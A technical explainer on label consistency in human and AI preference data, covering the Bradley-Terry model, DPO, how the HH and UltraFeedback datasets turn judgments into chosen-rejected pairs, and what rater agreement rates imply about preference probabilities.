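# Are preference labels deterministic? Label consistency in human and AI preference data, and its effect on preference learning

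## Preference labels and the probability model behind them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge considered better. Developers collect many of these labels and train language models on them so that the models write more of the kind of answer judges choose. These methods are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the judge may also be a language model asked to score responses or choose between them, known as an AI judge. Whether the labels are deterministic depends on what "deterministic" means.

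The unit of data is a comparison: one prompt, two responses, one verdict. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the data that the open-source training library TRL accepts, gives this example of a row:

```
{"prompt": "The sky is", "chosen": " blue.", "rejected": " green."}
```

The only record of the verdict is which text is stored under which field name. The format has no field for how many people saw the pair, how sure they were, or whether anyone picked green. Choosing between blue and green doesn't require a probability, but the format is the same for a comparison of two competent answers to a vague question.

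A verdict stored this way is a hard label, a single recorded choice with no probability attached. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the choice was. A hard label can be written as a soft label of 1 or 0, so one format can hold both. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such a format in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained agents on simulated robotics and Atari games by asking people to compare short video clips. With each pair they stored a distribution over the two clips that put all its weight on the clip the rater preferred, or half on each if the rater called them equally good. They dropped pairs that the rater could not compare.

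### What the probability is a probability of

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write the preference probability as

$$p^*(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathbb{1}\{h \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y' \text{ given } x\}\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, and $h$ is a human from the population of possible raters. The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if that person prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over people. If $p^* = 0.8$, four in five raters would choose $y$. Each label is a Bernoulli draw with probability $p^*$, and the dataset contains the results of these draws but not $p^*$ itself.

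All the randomness in this definition comes from who is asked, but the same person's answer can also vary. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a human whose choice between the same two options is drawn independently each time they are presented. A person who always picks the same option is a special case. AI judges can vary too. Many write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, and the software samples that reasoning at random, so two runs on identical input can produce different verdicts. For this reason, *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) treats the reasoning as a hidden random variable that influences the verdict.

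A preference probability is the chance that a rater drawn from a stated population, or one run of a stated judge, prefers response A to response B for a given prompt. Any such probability must specify what varies, because the same pair could have a probability of 0.8 across a pool of crowdworkers, 1 for a particular crowdworker and 0.6 for a particular judge.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Nobody can estimate a separate probability for every pair of texts that a language model might write. The usual shortcut is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the most common basis for reward models. It gives every response a single number, its reward $r(x, y)$, and derives the probability from the difference:

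$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. If response A's reward is 1.39 higher than response B's, then $\sigma(1.39) = 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$, and the model predicts that A wins four comparisons in five. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99. No finite difference gives exactly 1, and the argument that deterministic labels drive rewards to infinity starts from this fact.

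Differences in Elo ratings predict chess results in the same way. Because only differences in reward matter, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

In one account of this randomness, each response receives a noisy score at every comparison and the higher score wins. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses this idea to build a more general reward model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) of fixed shape. On this account, labels for the same pair are mixed when the two responses typically score about the same, and become nearly uniform as the gap between them widens.

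People also make mistakes, even when one option is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the predicted probability of choosing the higher-reward option never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference in reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated raters, models the two kinds of noise separately. One parameter controls how sharply the simulated rater responds to differences in reward. At zero the rater guesses, and as the parameter goes to infinity the rater becomes deterministic. A second parameter sets how often the rater's answer is flipped, whatever the difference in reward.

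What the formula leaves out matters here too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions:

- preferences are transitive;
- a single scalar reward determines them;
- only the difference in rewards affects the probability;
- comparisons are independent of one another, with no annotator effects.

The last of these means that the model has no term for who did the rating. Labels from a careful expert, a tired crowdworker and two people with opposed values all help fit the same $r$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends treating the model as a local approximation that is useful because it yields a simple loss. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that a reward function with one fixed value per response in effect averages over everyone who gave feedback. Such a function is mathematically deterministic, but this doesn't make the labels deterministic. With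 a fixed reward difference of 1.39, the model still predicts that one label in five will favor the response with the lower reward.

### From labels to a trained model

To fit the rewards, developers train a neural network $r_\phi$, the reward model, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable weights. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

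$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. At a margin of 1.39, that probability is 0.8 and the loss is $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$. If the rater had chosen the other response, the same rewards would have given a loss of $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$.

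Suppose ten raters judge the same pair, eight choose A and two choose B, and each verdict becomes a separate row in the dataset. During training, each of the eight rows pushes the gap between A and B up in proportion to the probability the model gives B, and each of the other two pushes it down in proportion to the probability of A. The pushes cancel when the model gives A a probability of 0.8, because $8 \times 0.2 = 2 \times 0.8$. A single row with the soft label 0.8 would balance at the same point. In general, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, minimising this loss brings the model's win probabilities as close as possible to the win rates in the data. If the data contain only one verdict for a pair, that win rate is 1 or 0.

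The reward model then serves to improve the language model. In this literature the language model is a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

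The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on text that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward offsets one unit of divergence. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Practice varies a good deal. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

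Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls it the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment. Its derivation starts from the known solution of the objective above for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

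The best policy takes the reference policy and reweights each response by the exponential of its reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and computing it is impractical. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference. Substituting into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss, which for a single comparison is

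$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x).$$

The index $i$ stands for $w$ (the chosen response) or $l$ (the rejected one), and training minimises the average of $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$ over the dataset.

The reward of a response is now computed from the policy itself, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes $\beta = 0.1$ as a common default. At that value, a margin of 1.39 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million. Because these are probabilities of whole responses, a relative shift of about 7% per token (a word or piece of a word) is enough to produce that factor over 200 tokens.

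### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, call a preference deterministic when $p^*$ is exactly 0 or 1, and contrast this with pairs where it is near one half. They also write that DPO and its variants implicitly assume an unambiguous winner in every pair. This is wrong about the probability model, which gives a probability of one half when the rewards are equal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) states the Bradley–Terry assumption explicitly, treating feedback as a draw from a Bernoulli distribution. The claim is more plausible as a criticism of what happens when each pair has only one label. Much of the confusion arises because "the labels are deterministic" can mean any of three things.

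"Deterministic" can mean only that the label is *recorded once*. The dataset stores one verdict for the pair, and every pass over the data uses that verdict. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, expect practical datasets to contain one annotation per pair, or a few at most.

Calling a preference label deterministic can mean that it is *repeatable*, so that the same rater or judge would give the same verdict if shown the pair again. Repeatability is the share of repeat showings on which the verdict stays the same.

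"Deterministic" can also mean that the label is *unanimous*, so that every rater in the population would give it. A label is deterministic in this sense when $p^*$ equals 0 or 1. The corresponding measure is the agreement rate, which is how often two different raters give the same label to the same pair.

In an invented example, a prompt asks how to keep fresh basil. Response A says, in two sentences, to stand the stems in a glass of water. Response B is a page long and covers freezing, drying and pesto. Suppose that 70% of raters always prefer the short answer and 10% always prefer the long one. The remaining 20% choose each answer half the time, depending on whether they feel like reading. The preference probability of A is then $0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, although only 20% of raters ever vary in their choice.

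One crowdworker sees the pair once and picks A, so the dataset gains one row with A as chosen and B as rejected. This label is not reliably repeatable, because the crowdworker may be one of the waverers, who would reverse their choice half the time. Across the population, the probability that a person gives the same answer twice is $0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, assuming people do not remember their earlier answer. The label is not unanimous either, since two different raters agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The same procedure would have produced the opposite row with probability 0.2, and that row would look just as certain.

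Asking a few more people may not expose the problem. Azar and colleagues point out that a true probability of 0.8 can easily look like 1 in a small sample. If three raters answer the basil question, the chance that all three pick A is $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$.

Other populations of raters would also give a 0.8 probability of choosing A. If 80% of raters always chose A and 20% always chose B, every rater's label would be perfectly repeatable, but the agreement rate between raters would still be 0.68. If every rater instead chose A 80% of the time, repeatability would also be 0.68. Distinguishing these cases requires repeat labels from the same raters as well as labels from new ones, so a dataset with one label per pair isn't enough. Unanimous labels are always repeatable, but a rater can also consistently give a label that other raters disagree with.

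For real datasets, we need to find out which of the three claims is true and which matters for training. The answers may differ, because whether a label is repeatable or unanimous depends on the raters, while a training run uses only the recorded row.

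## How judgments become chosen and rejected pairs

The people who build a preference dataset make several decisions when they turn raters' judgments into training data. Two widely used datasets show most of the common ones. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH), people chose between two responses in the middle of a conversation. For UltraFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored responses on a numerical scale, and other developers later converted the scores into pairs.

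### HH: a choice in a live chat

Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with language models. At each model turn, the interface showed two responses, and the worker picked one and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the *more harmful* response, so their pick is the one that training should discourage. The workers largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

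Workers also used a row of buttons to rate how strongly they preferred one response. The instructions told them to press one near the middle, a small A or a small B, if the two responses were equally helpful or unhelpful. At this point the record still held information about uncertainty, because the ratings separated easy choices from near ties. The ratings aren't preference probabilities, though, because they don't show how many other people would make the same choice.

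Bai and colleagues then removed this information. They kept only comparisons where the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference strength, and treated them all as binary and equally weighted. The resulting data contained no ties and did not distinguish a mild preference just above the cutoff from an overwhelming one.

Dropping the weakest answers also changes what the remaining labels measure, because they come only from raters with a strong preference on that pair rather than from all raters. Suppose ten people judge one pair. Four strongly prefer A, three weakly prefer A, two weakly prefer B and one strongly prefers B. The preference probability of A is 0.7, but after the weak answers are dropped, four of the remaining five favor A, so the filtered data give 0.8. Filtering can also lower the estimate. If two people strongly prefer A, five weakly prefer A, one weakly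 prefers B and two strongly prefer B, the probability is again 0.7, but the filtered data give 0.5.

Nobody can see this shift in HH, because each pair came from one worker's conversation and normally no one else judged it. Labeling projects often send some items to several people and compare the answers, or check them against "golden" labels prepared by researchers. Bai and colleagues found these methods hard to adapt to open-ended chat. They did have workers review one another's conversations, but agreement was a poor guide to quality because workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores.

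Anthropic's researchers selected workers by the quality of their writing, starting from a group of roughly 20 who had supplied about 80% of the data. The HH labels therefore come from a small group of workers who were never screened for consistency. When the researchers later labeled a sample, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

A small part of HH has labels that assume a worker's edit improves a response. Late in the project, some workers could edit a model's response. When they did, the dataset recorded the edited text as better than the original, instead of recording the worker's choice between the two model responses. This affected less than 10% of the data from that phase. The final collection held about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

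### UltraFeedback: scores first, pairs later

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge to collect far more feedback than people could give. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they collected one response from each of four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from weak open models to GPT-4.

GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To limit the subjectivity and randomness they expected in these ratings, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate one aspect at a time, gave it a written description of each score level, and required a rationale with each score. They also put all four responses in the same prompt, which makes the scores easier to compare. If GPT-4 had scored each response in a separate run, it could have scored a worse response more leniently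 and put it ahead of a better one.

These precautions reduce the randomness without measuring it. The dataset has one set of ratings per prompt, so it can't show how often a second run would have ranked the four responses differently.

In a separate pass, GPT-4 critiqued each response individually, then gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Each response therefore has two possible scores, the mean of its four aspect ratings and the overall score from its critique.

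Responses can tie on either number. In one example from the dataset, a user asks for the best time to take vitamin D supplements, and GPT-4 rated the four responses 3, 4, 5 and 5 on instruction-following. A chosen–rejected pair can't record a tie. Four responses allow six pairs per prompt, or 383,802 in total, but Cui and colleagues trained their reward model on 340,025 pairs from UltraFeedback. Ties probably account for much of the difference.

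Cui and colleagues also trained their reward model to give a larger reward margin to pairs whose scores were further apart. The scores they released therefore showed how much better one response was rated than another, but most of this information was lost in later versions of the dataset.

### Two rules, two winners

Those later versions come from binarization, which turns scores, votes or graded preferences into one chosen and one rejected response. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, produced the best-known one at Hugging Face to train a chat model with DPO. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring response as chosen and one of the other three, at random, as rejected. They picked at random instead of taking the worst response to add variety and make the training task harder. Their version is still in use, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment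 Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. Each prompt contributes only one pair, so the dataset omits five of the six possible comparisons between its four responses.

Accounts differ on which score decided the winner. Tunstall and colleagues write that they used the highest mean score. *Introducing Notus*, a post by the data annotation company Argilla, which examined the data, says they used the critique's overall score. Argilla then built its own version of the data from the mean of the aspect ratings and trained a model called Notus on it.

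The basil question from the previous section shows how the two rules can disagree. All the scores here are invented.

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Critique's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two sentences, stems in a glass of water | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| B: a page on freezing, drying and pesto | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 8 |
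| C: a confident recommendation of the fridge | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 5 |
| D: instructions for growing basil from seed | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 | 3 |

The chosen response is A if the mean is used and B if the overall score is used. Using the mean, the stored row is A over B, A over C or A over D, each with probability 1/3. The score gap is 0.25 for A over B and 1.75 for A over D, but the "chosen" and "rejected" labels don't record this difference.

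In the real data, Argilla found that the two rules pick different winners for around 30,000 of about 63,000 prompts, but direct contradictions between the stored pairs should be much rarer. The two versions contradict each other on the basil prompt only if the first stores A over B and the second stores B over A. With separate random draws, the probability of this is $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$. Applied to 30,000 prompts, this gives roughly 3,300 reversed pairs. For the rest of the 30,000, the two versions compare different pairs of responses, so their rows are compatible.

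This may help explain why the choice of rule had so little effect on the trained models. Argilla trained Notus with the Zephyr recipe. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, Argilla reports scores of 91.42% for Notus and 90.60% for Zephyr. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty of about one point that Tunstall and colleagues give for Zephyr's score. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34.

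Some of the disagreement between the rules came from an error in the overall scores. When Argilla sorted the data by score, it found poor responses that had highly negative critiques but an overall score of 10, the highest possible. It reported the problem to the maintainers of UltraFeedback and to the Zephyr team, and had narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples when it published its account. If the same error affected response D in the table, the overall-score rule would make the seed-growing instructions the chosen response and one of the three better answers the rejected one.

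But 2,000 faulty examples can explain at most about one in fifteen of the 30,000 disagreements. GPT-4 gave the overall scores one response at a time, so its standard could drift between responses, which could explain more of them. Cui and colleagues suggest this drift, along with the coarseness of a single overall number, as the reason a reward model trained with the overall scores did worse on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons. It predicted 62.0% of the human choices, against 65.2% for a model trained with the mean ratings. On the three other test sets the two models were within about a point of each other, so this is fairly thin evidence for drift.

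*MAPES* (2026) provides a check on how closely the overall verdict follows the aspect ratings. It starts with 43,080 binarized UltraFeedback pairs in which the overall preference favors the chosen response, then discards the 5,417 pairs (about one in eight) in which the chosen response doesn't beat the rejected one on any of the four aspects. In these pairs, the overall judgment may reflect a quality that the four ratings missed, or it may be noise, and we can't tell which from the stored pair.

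### A verdict is also a choice between values

Averaging the four ratings gives them equal weight. If helpfulness counts double in the basil example, A's score is $(5+5+5+2\times 3)/5 = 4.2$ and B's is $(4+4+4+2\times 5)/5 = 4.4$, so B wins even though GPT-4's ratings haven't changed. Neither weighting is a mistake, since one person could reasonably want a short, reliable answer and another a thorough one.

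*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, rescores 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with independent reward models. Two general-purpose models scored the chosen response higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a model trained to judge safety did so in only 45.2%, slightly below chance. The study interprets this as a sign that the binarized labels represent one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

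The safety result is weaker than it looks. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is a little over four percentage points, so the true rate could be just under 50%. Cui and colleagues also did not deliberately include safety-oriented conversations in UltraFeedback. On a question about storing basil, a safety scorer has almost nothing to judge, and its preference may depend on something incidental such as length or caution. If most of the pairs raise no safety issue, agreement should be near 50%. A test limited to pairs in which the more helpful answer is also riskier would measure the trade-off better.

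The general-purpose models' disagreement with the labels is harder to dismiss, because these models are supposed to measure much the same thing as the labels. They score the rejected response higher in about a quarter of the pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports a similar result with a different reward model, which agreed with the labels in 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and three other open datasets. The paper suggests that some labels may be arbitrary or may concern nearly identical responses. Agreement was higher for pairs of programming answers, possibly because a missing feature or a syntax error makes the worse answer obvious.

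These percentages are evidence against the labels being unanimous, because models trained on different data should reproduce nearly all unanimous labels. They aren't error rates for the labels, since a reward model can be wrong too.

### Why the selected pairs never contradict each other

Although judges disagree, no two rows of a binarized dataset like Argilla's conflict, because of how the pairs are built. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes the general method. For each prompt, a developer samples $N$ responses and a judge picks the best one as chosen. The rejected response is either a random one of the others (best against random) or the lowest-ranked (best against worst). In the paper's analysis, the judge follows a fixed score $r^*$ with no ties.

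If two responses $y$ and $y'$ are in the same batch and $r^*(y) > r^*(y')$, then $y'$ can't be the best of that batch. So $y'$ never appears as chosen with $y$ as rejected, however many batches the developer samples, and every pair that appears in the dataset has an observed win rate of exactly 1 or 0. The data also can't contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because A would have to score higher than itself.

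The Bradley–Terry model can't give a preference probability of exactly 0 or 1 with finite rewards, so it can't exactly represent data in which the same response always wins. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model to such data amounts to widening the reward margin between the better and worse response in every pair, without limit unless something bounds the rewards.

They compare this with a design in which the rejected response comes from a fresh, independent draw instead of the same batch. Suppose that a model can give only three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3, and that the judge always ranks them in that order. With $N = 2$, the best of two draws is A with probability 5/9, B with probability 3/9 and C with probability 1/9. The independently drawn response is A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. The dataset then contains

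$$\Pr(\text{A chosen, B rejected}) = \tfrac{5}{9}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{5}{27}, \qquad \Pr(\text{B chosen, A rejected}) = \tfrac{3}{9}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{3}{27}.$$

A wins 62.5% of its comparisons with B, or 81.25% with $N = 4$. The judge always prefers A to B in both cases, but B is sometimes the chosen response because it won a batch that didn't include A. Pairing the best response with another from the same batch would give A a win rate of 100%.

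Depending on how the developer selects responses, a perfectly consistent judge can produce data in which the apparent probability of preferring one response to another is 62.5%, 81.25% or 100%. Pukdee and colleagues show that the independent design fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a reward equal to the logarithm of how many times more often a response appears as best of $N$ than as an ordinary sample. The resulting probabilities describe the sampling procedure and contain no information about doubt or disagreement.

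The two designs become more alike as $N$ grows. If responses rarely tie, a fresh draw beats the best of $N$ others with probability $1/(N+1)$, which is one in five for a batch of four and one in 65 for a batch of 64. The choice of design would therefore matter for UltraFeedback, which has batches of four.

Unlike in this idealized setting, UltraFeedback's four responses come from different models, and GPT-4's scores sometimes tie. But Argilla avoided ties when it drew the rejected response, so the chosen response always has the higher recorded score and the argument holds. It also holds for another version that Argilla lists on Hugging Face, which keeps every rejected response for each chosen one and so can have several rows for the same prompt, all with the same chosen response.

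The dataset builders kept the scores from GPT-4's first run and derived every pair from them, so the recorded scores never vary. GPT-4 might well order the responses differently on a second run. In the terms of the previous section, the label is recorded once, and the absence of contradictions does not show whether it is repeatable or unanimous.

Selection also affects how certain the labels are. Pairing the best response with the worst tends to choose the widest gap in the batch. In the basil table, the mean rule would select A over D, which most judges would probably repeat. It would leave out the close call between A and B, as well as C against D. Pukdee and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which larger batches widen the margins but underrepresent comparisons between middling responses. High repeatability on the selected pairs therefore wouldn't show that the same judge is reliable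 on the pairs left out.

The later phases of HH made the choices harder by improving the responses, whereas dropping the weakest preferences removed many of the hard choices from the record. In these phases, workers compared responses from improved models, or responses that an earlier reward model had helped to select. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both responses scored highly, partly because such responses tend to have similar scores.

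Much of the certainty in both datasets thus comes from the storage format and the selection of pairs. Because each pair has only one verdict, neither dataset can show how much of the certainty comes from the judges.

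## How consistently people label the same pair

Researchers need a second label for the same pair to find out how much of the certainty comes from the judges. They have measured agreement between people for several preference datasets, but have rarely measured whether the same person labels a pair the same way twice.

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the HH crowdworkers comes from about 320 comparisons in the test set. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with similar projects; coin flips would give 50%. They suspect that the sample partly explains the low figure, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Agreement on HH as a whole may therefore be somewhat higher. A sample this small also has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points.

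Agreement depends on what the raters have to decide. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness. When workers instead gave one overall preference, on responses from the same round of collection, agreement fell to 61.65%. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organized answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. Two workers who agree on both points can still prefer different responses overall because they weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently.

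Dai and colleagues also had researchers inspect 10% of the labels. The researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones. The lower approval rate is probably still well above the 61.65% agreement between workers, because accepting a label is easier than independently arriving at the same one. An inspector might approve either verdict on a close call, so approval rates are weak evidence of whether a label is unanimous.

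### From an agreement rate to a preference probability

For the basil question, a preference probability of 0.8 gave an agreement rate of 0.68. Working backwards is harder, because each pair in a dataset can have its own probability. If two raters come independently from one population, they agree on a pair with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the preference probability of one of the responses. Averaged over all the pairs, the agreement rate is

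$$a = \mathbb{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\big].$$

The agreement rate therefore determines only the average squared distance of the probabilities from one half. For $a = 0.63$, that average is 0.065.

Very different datasets can have this 63% average. Raters could prefer the favored response with the same probability in every pair, $0.5 + \sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.755$. Or 26% of the pairs could be unanimous and the other 74% could be coin flips, since $0.26 + 0.74 \times 0.5 = 0.63$. In the first dataset, raters are not unanimous on any pair, but every label is some evidence of what most raters prefer. In the second, about a quarter of the labels are deterministic in the strictest sense, and the rest contain no information about the population's preference. Many mixtures in between would also average 63%.

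The same calculation for the rates in *Safe RLHF* gives:

| Agreement rate | Probability, if it is the same for every pair | Share of unanimous pairs, if the rest are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 61.65% (overall preference) | 0.741 | 23% |
| 63% (the HH figure, treated as one population) | 0.755 | 26% |
| 66.53% (safety) | 0.787 | 33% |
| 69.00% (helpfulness) | 0.808 | 38% |

If each pair has only one label, even the agreement rate is unknown, and telling the cases apart requires further assumptions, for example that similar pairs have similar probabilities.

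Adding a third rater doesn't distinguish the two datasets either, if it is arbitrary which response is called A. Three raters all agree on a pair with probability $1 - 3p(1-p)$. The average of this over pairs depends only on the average of $p(1-p)$, as the agreement rate does, so both datasets would have 3–0 splits on 44.5% of their pairs. Four raters would all agree on about 33% of pairs in the first dataset and 35% in the second, a difference detectable only in a large sample. With 25 raters, fewer than one pair in a thousand would get a unanimous label in the first dataset, where every pair has a probability of 0.755, compared with 26% in the mixed dataset.

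In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each of ten response pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts. The spread of answers varied widely from pair to pair, so a single probability shared by all pairs doesn't fit these data. On some pairs, the raters divided almost evenly across all the options.

These results probably overstate how much people disagree on ordinary prompts. Jiang and colleagues chose prompts with no single correct answer. They also measured disagreement by entropy, which is highest when raters use all the options equally. This measure counts two people who both prefer A as disagreeing if one prefers it strongly and the other weakly.

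The calculation doesn't strictly apply to HH, because Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers are not one population. The published 63% agreement between the two groups is compatible with anything from 53% to 100% agreement among the crowdworkers, whose labels make up the dataset. If the researchers always agreed with one another, and each crowdworker had a 63% chance of choosing the researchers' favorite on every pair, two crowdworkers would agree only $0.63^2 + 0.37^2 \approx 53\%$ of the time. If instead each group was unanimous, but the groups preferred different responses on 37% of pairs, any two crowdworkers would always agree.

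One result is weak evidence against the upper end of that range. The largest reward model learned from the crowdworkers' labels, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This could happen if individual labels were noisy and the model averaged out some of the noise, which unanimous labels would not have. The evidence is weak because the difference and the sample were both small.

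### Majority shares and ties

In some datasets, several raters label each pair. A common measure of their agreement is the majority share, the fraction of raters who chose the more popular response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports average majority shares for three human-rated datasets: MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which compare chatbot responses, and Reddit TL;DR, which compares summaries of Reddit posts.

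In a small panel, the majority share overestimates the preference probability on average, because the majority is identified only after the votes are in. If three raters flip coins, they split 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 the rest of the time, so the average majority share is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.75$, although the true probability is 0.5. With four raters the average is about 0.69, and even with 25 it is 0.58.

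| Dataset | Raters per pair | Published majority share | Share expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5, average 3.5 | 74% | 72–73% |
| Reddit TL;DR | at least 2, average 7.56 | 84% | at most 75% |

The MultiPref figure of 63% is lower than coin flips would produce, since the expected majority share is at least 69% when four independent raters each pick a side. The cause is probably ties, which MultiPref's raters could choose. Halpern and colleagues write that they excluded tied annotations, but the vote fractions they list are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Removing one tied vote from a panel of four would leave three votes, so some fractions would be thirds. Their absence suggests that tied votes were still counted in the denominator, so that one vote for A and three ties became 0.25. If so, the 63% combines disagreement with indifference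 and can't be converted into a preference probability. It is also unrelated to the 63% agreement rate in HH.

The HelpSteer2 figure is barely above the coin-flip level, but another measure of the same dataset, described below, shows agreement well above chance. The raters scored each response from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two, so two responses could easily get the same score, and the majority share depends on how these ties are counted.

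Only the Reddit TL;DR figure, from labelers who had to choose the better of two summaries, is clearly higher than coin flips would give. With two raters, the majority share is 1 when they agree and 0.5 when they don't, so the agreement rate is twice the average majority share, minus 1. The same formula holds for three raters, and larger panels inflate the majority share less, so an average of 84% implies that two raters agree at least 68% of the time. This covers only a small part of the dataset, because most comparisons had one label and Halpern and colleagues kept the 3,217 that had two or more.

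The two measures can differ a good deal on the same votes. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a 2026 study in which people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, the majority share averaged 65.2% but the agreement rate was 56.0%. A reader who saw only the majority share could easily think the raters had a fairly clear preference.

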